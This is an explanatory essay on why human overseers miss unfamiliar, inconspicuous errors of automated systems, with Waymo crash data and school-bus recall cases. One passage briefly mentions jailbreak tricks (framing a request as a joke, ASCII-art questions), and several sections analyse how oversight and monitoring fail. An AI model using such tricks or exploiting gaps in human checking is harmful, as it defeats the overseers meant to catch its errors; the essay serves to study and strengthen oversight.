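# Unfamiliar errors of automated systems and whether human overseers detect them

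## How fewer errors can leave more undetected

Automation is the transfer of a task, or part of one, from people to machines. It came to industrial plants and aircraft decades ago and has since spread to hospitals, cars, programming and writing. Organisations often automate a task because the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. It still makes some, so they usually keep a person, the overseer, to notice and correct them. The overseer may be a pilot, a pharmacist, a reviewer of computer code, or a remote assistant who advises a driverless car from an office. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and judges its success by how much it reduces the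 likelihood and severity of harm.

How well an overseer does depends on the kinds of error as well as their number. Every person and every system has an error profile, meaning the kinds of error they make and each kind's share of the total. A tired clerk copying figures sometimes swaps two digits, while a program never does that but may copy every figure from the wrong column. Automation often changes the profile while lowering the total, and some of the new errors are unfamiliar, meaning that people doing the same task rarely make them. An undetected error is one that passes every check and takes effect, as when a patient receives the wrong dose or faulty code goes into service. Most checkers learned by checking other people's work. If they are worse at catching the machine's kinds of error, more errors can go undetected even though fewer are made.

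### The arithmetic

Let nₖ be the number of errors of kind k, and dₖ the share of them that the checks catch. The number of undetected errors, U, is then the sum over all kinds:

U = Σₖ nₖ(1 − dₖ)

In an invented example, people doing some task make 100 errors and their checkers catch 90% of them, so 10 get through. A machine then takes over and makes 40 errors. Of these, 20 are familiar, and the checkers still catch 90% of them. The other 20 are unfamiliar, and the checkers catch 40% of them.

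| Errors (invented figures) | Number | Share caught | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Machine, familiar | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Machine, unfamiliar | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Machine, total | 40 | 65% | 26 | 14 |

Total errors have fallen by 60%, but undetected errors have risen from 10 to 14. To keep undetected errors from rising above 10, the checkers would have to catch at least 30 of the machine's 40 errors, or 75%. If they still catch 90% of the familiar errors, they would have to catch 60% of the unfamiliar ones instead of 40%.

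If 12 of the machine's 40 errors were unfamiliar, it would leave as many undetected as the people do. A machine that made 10 errors or fewer could not leave more undetected than the people, even if nobody checked it. The problem arises in a middle range, where the machine is good enough to take over the task but still errs often enough for checking to matter. The formula also gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a fatal dose, so anyone using it to decide about safety would want to multiply each term by the harm that one such error causes.

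*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same expression for a single kind of error. If people submit V outputs for review, each with a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect an error with probability d, then Vp(1 − d) errors go undetected. Institutions see and respond to only the detected errors, Vpd. In the invented example, these fall from 90 to 26. A manager reading the log of corrections would conclude that the machine had cut mistakes by 71%, and would have no record of the four extra errors that got through.

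Ordinary records are therefore a poor guide to the catch rate. Planting errors measures it more directly, because the total number of planted errors is known. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the system's ratings and objected to 10% of its correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

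Another weakness of the example is that it holds the catch rates fixed, whereas in practice people check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, writes the rate of undetected errors as q(1 − s), where q is the chance that a draft contains an error and s is the chance that the worker finds it. The more minutes the worker spends looking, the higher s is. A worker who knows q and weighs those minutes against the time a missed error would waste will stop checking at the same rate of undetected errors however good the machine is. Lijo's illustrative worker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. About 0.85% of drafts then go out with an error, whether the machine errs in 10% of drafts or in 2%. At 10%, the worker checks for about 12 minutes and catches roughly 92% of the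 errors; at 2%, the worker checks for about 4 minutes and catches 58%. The better machine saves time but does not reduce the errors in the finished work. That happens only when the machine errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

That outcome assumes the worker judges the error rate correctly. In the same model, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are lets ten times as many through, provided they still see some reason to check. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. No human checkers took part, so this remains a prediction for people. In a related finding, however, known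 as the low-prevalence effect, people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. A checker trained on human work may similarly underestimate how common unfamiliar errors are, and would have little reason to spend time looking for a kind of error they have never met.

### How people spot each other's mistakes

Few checkers can verify everything, so they look hardest where detection cues, signs that make a checker suspect an error, lead them to expect one. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe four cues that human mistakes provide. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, as most would with calculus. These mistakes cluster, so one calculus mistake is a reason to expect others nearby. They are more likely when people are tired or distracted. They also often come with admitted ignorance,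 so a person who gets some calculus questions wrong will answer others with "I don't know".

Institutions have built their checks around these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after doing the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery and count the instruments. Each routine is designed for a particular pattern of errors, so rotating staff does nothing about errors unrelated to tiredness.

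According to Schneier and Sanders, large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, offer none of the four cues. Their errors seem to occur at random and to be spread evenly across subjects, and a model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The essay's example is a model that might be equally likely to get a calculus question wrong and to propose that cabbages eat goats. If this is correct, a reviewer can't treat several sound pages on a topic as decent evidence about the next page, as they could with a human author. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same concern to AI-generated research and calls such errors "alien mistakes".

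Schneier and Sanders were writing in January 2025, about the models of that time, and their essay offers examples and no measurements of its own. Whether AI errors really scatter like this is something that only tests on the same questions for people and models can settle. The essay also concedes that some of the strangeness is more human than it first appears. LLMs give different answers when the wording of a question changes, and so do people in opinion polls. They favour familiar names, perhaps as people reach for whatever comes to mind first, and some lose track of the middle of a long document. Several of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, are tricks that people use on each other. (Others would fool no human. One group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing them as pictures made of typed characters.)

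Errors that resemble human ones count as familiar errors in the arithmetic, and existing checks will work on them about as well as they ever did. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, which would raise the catch rate without lowering the number of errors. They also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that suits machines better than people.

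### Unfamiliar errors and inconspicuous errors

The goat-eating cabbage is a problem for the argument, because any reader would notice it. Chatbots have also told people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. These errors are unfamiliar, since hardly any human adviser would make them, but almost every reader would notice them. If all unfamiliar errors were like this, the 40% catch rate in the invented example would be far too low, and the machine with the strangest errors would be the easiest to oversee. The argument works only if a good share of unfamiliar errors are also inconspicuous, a separate property which means that they look like correct work to someone paying an ordinary amount of attention.

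Many familiar errors are hard to notice. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, contrast two misspellings: "trcak" for "track" and "trial" for "trail". A reader can reject "trcak" from its letters alone because it is not a word, but has to fit "trial" into the sentence to see that it is wrong. Schotter and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that proofreaders change how they read to suit the errors they are looking for. A word's predictability from context affected their eye movements more than in ordinary reading only when they were looking for real words in the wrong place. This suggests, though the experiment did not test it, that a checker looking for one kind of error is poorly prepared to catch another.

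In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015), 48 adults proofread passages of about 350 words, each containing eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning (such as "moon" for "sun"). They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. By the formula, these rates leave about 9.8 of a passage's 24 errors in place. If a writing tool removed every spelling and grammar error but added nine new errors of meaning, the total would drop from 24 to 17, but about 10.4 would remain after proofreading. So at measured catch rates, fewer errors can leave more undetected even when all of them are familiar, as long as the errors that remain are the inconspicuous ones.

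*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Its 36 participants, all programmers, worked with an AI coding agent whose code sometimes contained defects that the researchers had planted. The participants readily noticed defects that made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem. When a defect passed the check, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. One of the defects that passed was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, a mistake any human programmer might make. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% applies to this set of defects and not to code in general.

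Errors that are both unfamiliar and inconspicuous are the hardest to detect. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who had received a citation from an AI system to an article that did not exist. Honest human authors get page numbers wrong but seldom invent a whole article, so readers have little reason to suspect that a cited article is invented. The invented reference also looks like any other until someone tries to look it up.

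### What catching an error requires

An overseer can stop an error only if several things are true together:

- the error is visible in what the overseer sees;
- the overseer knows the right answer, or enough to doubt the wrong one;
- the overseer is looking;
- there is time to act before the error takes effect.

Gaube and colleagues give a similar list and add authority, since an overseer may see the problem but lack permission to stop the system. Every condition is necessary, so a small weakness in each can leave many errors uncaught. If each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer catches only 41% of the errors.

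In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 40 they examined something that the task's requirements put at risk, and in 35 the result exposed the defect. They understood what they were seeing in 30 and fixed the code in 26. Two more fixes came by other routes. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, was between checking at all and checking the right thing, which is where a wrong idea of the likely errors would do harm.

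Long before LLMs, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation undermines the conditions for catching errors. She wrote about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over on the rare occasions when it fails.

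Recognizing a fault and watching for one are both harder than they sound. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for its effects, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The operator may also have no way to know the right answer. If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

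Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm also has no time to do this, has had little recent practice, and faces a plant that is already behaving abnormally. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

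A process plant has target values for temperature and pressure, but much AI-generated work has no such reference, and the person who asked for it is often the only overseer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. This is a position paper, and they call the evidence that Bainbridge's irony applies to agents "emerging".

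Overseers can also follow an automated system's output even when evidence in plain view contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the system gave no warning. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. It also found that people monitor a system less well when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

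If that is right, an organisation cannot raise its catch rate much by telling people to be careful. Even the effect of seeing the machine fail may wear off quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues observed programmers who fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

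## Which crashes driverless cars avoid and which remain

Driving offers unusually good evidence of what happens when machines replace people, because police and insurers were counting crashes long before driverless cars existed. The hardware and software that drive these cars are called an automated driving system (ADS). Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a ride-hailing service, because other American operators publish few or no figures for the miles they drive. A Waymo car can request information from a remote assistant when its software can't interpret a situation, but nobody sits at the wheel ready to correct it.

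### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. About 3 crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo needs the police report to class an injury as serious, so a few recent cases may still be missing. The counts include crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

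The size of the reduction depends on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate of 3.77. Its researchers start from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. They then correct for crashes that are not reported to the police. A federal order requires Waymo to report even minor crashes, while the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. If police records include only 68% of these crashes, the true number is 47% higher than the recorded number. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

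The researchers also adjust for location. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so the researchers weight each district's human crash rate by the miles Waymo drives there. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The comparison includes almost no driving in snow, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

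Finally, the unit is a vehicle involved in a crash, rather than a crash. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Comparing Waymo's crash involvements per mile with human crashes per mile would therefore make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

### A different mix of crashes

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted crashes over the fleet's first 56.7 million miles into eleven types. Waymo now publishes the same breakdown for its full mileage. Multiplying the two published rates by 271.3 million miles gives about 1,023 injury crashes for human drivers and 182 for Waymo. Each type's share is calculated from these totals.

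| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Share | Waymo | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 39% | 15 | 8% | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 17% | 88 | 48% | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 9% | 7 | 4% | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 7% | 2 | 1% | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 7% | 12 | 7% | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 6% | 9 | 5% | −86% |
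| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 5% | 23 | 13% | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 4% | 8 | 4% | −82% |
| All other types (remainder) | 54 | 5% | 18 | 10% | −67% |

Waymo's driverless cars have almost no intersection crashes, the largest group for human drivers, and almost no crashes in which a car leaves the road or hits an object by itself. Their rate of front-to-rear crashes is still about half that of human drivers, so these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with a sixth for human drivers. The rate for all other crashes combined is 89% lower.

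Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the table combines the car's errors with those of other road users. The front-to-rear row includes crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, so by itself it doesn't show that driverless cars are bad at keeping their distance.

### Who runs into whom

For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Many of the reports concerned trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates, events off public roads, events that weren't crashes, and cases where a person was driving the automated car. For each of the remaining 736,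 they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same metropolitan areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. In front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead twice and another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times. Per mile, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 95% interval for the 40% figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so Waymos may be rear-ended about as often as human-driven cars.

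Other drivers' errors therefore seem to cause most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes. A car can avoid running into things by monitoring the road and leaving a gap, but it has much less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

The overall figures of 68% and 82% differ less than they appear to, because the first covers all crashes worth reporting to the police and the second only those with an injury. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, with 0.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. They cut Waymo's count down to the crashes people would have reported, instead of raising the human count to allow for unreported ones. For instance, if someone complained of pain but left the scene, they judged that the police would probably not have heard of the crash. They also did not adjust for the districts in which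 Waymo drives. Because the two methods make such different assumptions, they are unlikely to share the same mistake in the benchmark, though both rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

The results for single cities and rare crash types are much weaker. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's later record is better evidence on cyclists, with 9 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65.

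Waymo's results also can't be assumed to hold for other companies' cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

Companies must report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines what type of crash is likely once a crash has happened. This method can show how driverless cars' crashes differ from people's for every operator that files reports, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often.

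Jang narrowed 3,773 NHTSA filings to 2,450 distinct incidents from 2021 to 2026. The data on human drivers came from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes that so far runs to 2024, which left 828 incidents to compare, 576 of them with no driver on board. Teoh and colleagues had called reading the reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang had a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each operator's account and assign it to one of the crash types used in the police data.

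Operators report many bumps that no driver would mention to the police, so Jang filtered the incidents in two ways. One filter kept only crashes with an evident injury, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle. For the other, the model applied written rules about what a reasonable person would report. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters and several variations of them.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes passed the test. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because Jang could compare the model's labels with the coded fields on the same forms. The model had found every single-vehicle crash and wrongly added some others,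 so the true share is even lower. The forms don't allow the same check for turning crashes. Both findings are consistent with Waymo's table, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

For rear-end crashes, Jang calculated the ratio of striking to struck vehicles. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because each two-car crash has one of each. Among driverless cars it was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23, or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. Without Waymo it was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Teoh and colleagues' counts, 2 striking and 13 struck, give a similar ratio of 0.15.

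This method uses the number of times a car gets hit to measure how much it is on the road. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang checked for this by looking at how often cars were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This does not support the suspicion of abrupt braking, although a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

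Driverless cars were also often stationary in other types of crash, including 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, compared with 6% for human drivers in the same position. A stationary car may have stopped to avoid the collision or stopped where nobody expected it to, and the data don't distinguish the two. Some older evidence suggests that expectations matter. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 322 crashes from California's reports on self-driving cars up to January 2024. It found damage most often at the rear of the automated car and listed expectations of certain behaviour among the causes of crashes at intersections.

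### Three traps in the crash reports

Jang warns that several features of the federal data could mislead analysts, starting with the towing records. In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the automated car, and in 159 it took the other vehicle. Damage alone can't explain this difference, because the automated cars were usually the ones standing still when hit. Operators send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the only problem is a knocked sensor. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. If only the other vehicle's tow counts, no reversing crash qualifies as serious. An analyst unaware of the towing policy could easily report a new kind of driverless error that doesn't exist.

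Empty cars also skew the comparison of injuries, since 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with no occupants to injure. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that passed the severity filter, compared with 66% of the human ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This correction is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times from trips without them.

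The third problem is that the operators write the accounts. According to the form's contact fields, which record where the vehicles touched, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes that Jang could check. The language model, using the operators' descriptions of the same crashes, identified it as the striking vehicle in 7. The model was instructed to ignore blame and go by the points of contact, but its answers still tended to match the operator's version. Jang therefore used the contact fields, not the model's answers, for the ratio of 0.121. Teoh and colleagues used the written accounts to identify the striking vehicle, so their figure of 91% may be somewhat too favourable.

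Some written accounts also omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form. The model judged 20 of the 112 crashes with an airbag deployment too minor for a police report, and none of those 20 written accounts mentioned the airbag. An overseer who read only the written account would miss these crashes too.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo calculates its own safety figures and benefits when they are favorable. The company replies that federal law requires the crash reports, that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that journals have reviewed the method. The IIHS study is a stronger answer to concerns about bias because its researchers built their own benchmark. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), however, the institute's president, David Harkey, called the federal data inadequate for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.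 Reporting has already failed in one important case, in which Cruise did not report fully on a crash that injured a pedestrian and later reached a settlement with NHTSA.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, texting or racing, and one could reasonably want a driverless car to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo answers that its cars replace average driving, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people without knowing how many miles they drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. This comparison accounts for the age of people's cars but doesn't exclude drunk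 drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

Empty cars also affect Waymo's own figures, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Waymo concedes that this explains part of its lower injury rate, but points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good reply about the number of crashes, but claims about how severe a typical crash is still need Jang's correction.

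Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable one. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate they would be involved in about six in 271.3 million miles, so one or two more or fewer crashes would change the result considerably.

Robotaxis could also add to traffic, and Teoh and colleagues note that this might reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. At the published rates, a Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. That seems unlikely for trips that people would otherwise make by car. But a robotaxi that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds some risk without taking a human driver off the road.

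### What a crash count cannot register

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo. If a Waymo swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out the crash, even though Waymo may have to report it to NHTSA. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records don't count untouched vehicles in human crashes either. Still, the rule could hide a difference if driverless cars disturb the traffic around them more or less than human drivers do.

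The count also gives a strange error the same weight as an ordinary one. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them, probably causing further injuries. Few human drivers would drive on with a person under the car. In a table of crash types, this counts as one pedestrian crash with an injury, but Teoh and colleagues name it as one of two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

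Most driving errors don't cause a collision, because the road happens to be empty or someone else brakes in time. A fleet could therefore repeat the same traffic violation or dangerous manoeuvre many times while its crash rate kept falling.

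## Driverless cars at school buses, closed freeways and flooded roads

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were loading children, entered freeway lanes closed for construction, and failed to stop for a flooded road. Waymo filed a safety recall for each fault, which is a formal notice to NHTSA describing a safety defect and its remedy. A recall of an ordinary car usually sends the owner to a garage, but Waymo owns its whole fleet and can fix a fault by changing the software. The recall reports contain Waymo's own explanation of why the cars behaved as they did, which a table of crashes can't provide.

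### Why cars that had stopped drove on

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) extended, and must stay stopped while the signals are on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars failed to do so. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road while the bus's signals were still active.

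The software wrongly put making way for the bus ahead of waiting for it, though both are sensible aims. Few people would make this error, because someone who has stopped for a school bus knows why they stopped and would not drive past the children to help the bus driver. Human drivers who pass a school bus have presumably missed the signals or don't want to wait. To a bystander, however, the Waymo looks much like an impatient driver, even though its error has a different and less familiar cause.

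The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo later traced to it came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. A company committee decided on 30 October to send a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the fault. On 2 December its safety board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. No collisions had occurred.

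### What the cameras recorded and who looked

Waymo's own field monitoring recorded the event of 22 September, which led to no citation. On the same day, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo that stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had only this incident on file, but it judged that there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said in its defence that the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

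The Atlanta video led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to search footage from its own buses' cameras, and it found many more cases. Its bus drivers had reported none of them, according to Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers may have been so used to cars passing illegally that they didn't think another was worth reporting. American motorists illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to a survey by state directors of school transport reported in Education Week (2026).

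A camera on the bus is a good check for this kind of error because it records every vehicle that passes, with or without a cue that something is wrong. Austin's cameras had recorded the evidence for weeks before anyone asked whether one operator's cars kept appearing in it.

By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 school bus passings since the school year began. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district pointed out that five had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

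The five later passings are weaker evidence against the correction than the letter suggests, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of these cars may still have had the old software. The passings after that date are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to a statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 19 December another moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Austin ISD had issued 25 tickets by early March, and there was another passing on 25 March.

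In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction was complete. Most of Austin's 25 tickets came before then, so the agency must know of many illegal passes that Austin's cameras missed or that happened in other cities. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it.

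It is still disputed whether Waymo's cars were ever worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo said in December 2025 that its correction had made them better than human drivers. Koopman, who writes on the safety of driverless cars, made a rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling the dispute would require knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Koopman also wondered whether the cars had been passing stopped buses unnoticed before the autumn. The recall report dates the fault to the August release, but it covers only the incidents that Waymo attributes to that fault.

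### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a four-lane street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed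 by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anybody.

The software performed well until it received the answer. It had stopped the car when four human drivers did not stop, and it had sent a human assistant the right question. The assistant then made a mistake that any person might make, and the car treated the answer as permission to go. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since the machine followed a person's wrong advice.

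The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered as they did. Its investigation, which it later extended to the passing of 25 March, is meant to establish a probable cause. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, raises the possibility that the assistant had no American driving licence or that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter when the car is standing still and the stop arm stays out for many seconds. A poor view or a hurried judgement seems more likely, though nothing published so far confirms either.

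All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin car followed such advice, possibly because of how the software's judgement was combined with the remote assistant's. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly judges a bus's signals to be off in 5% of cases and an assistant does so in 2%. If the assistant's answer is final, the car passes the bus illegally in 2% of cases. If the car may go only when both judge the signals to be off, and their mistakes are independent, it passes illegally in 0.1% of cases. But the car will then sometimes sit in the road when it could have gone, which is the problem that remote assistance exists to solve.

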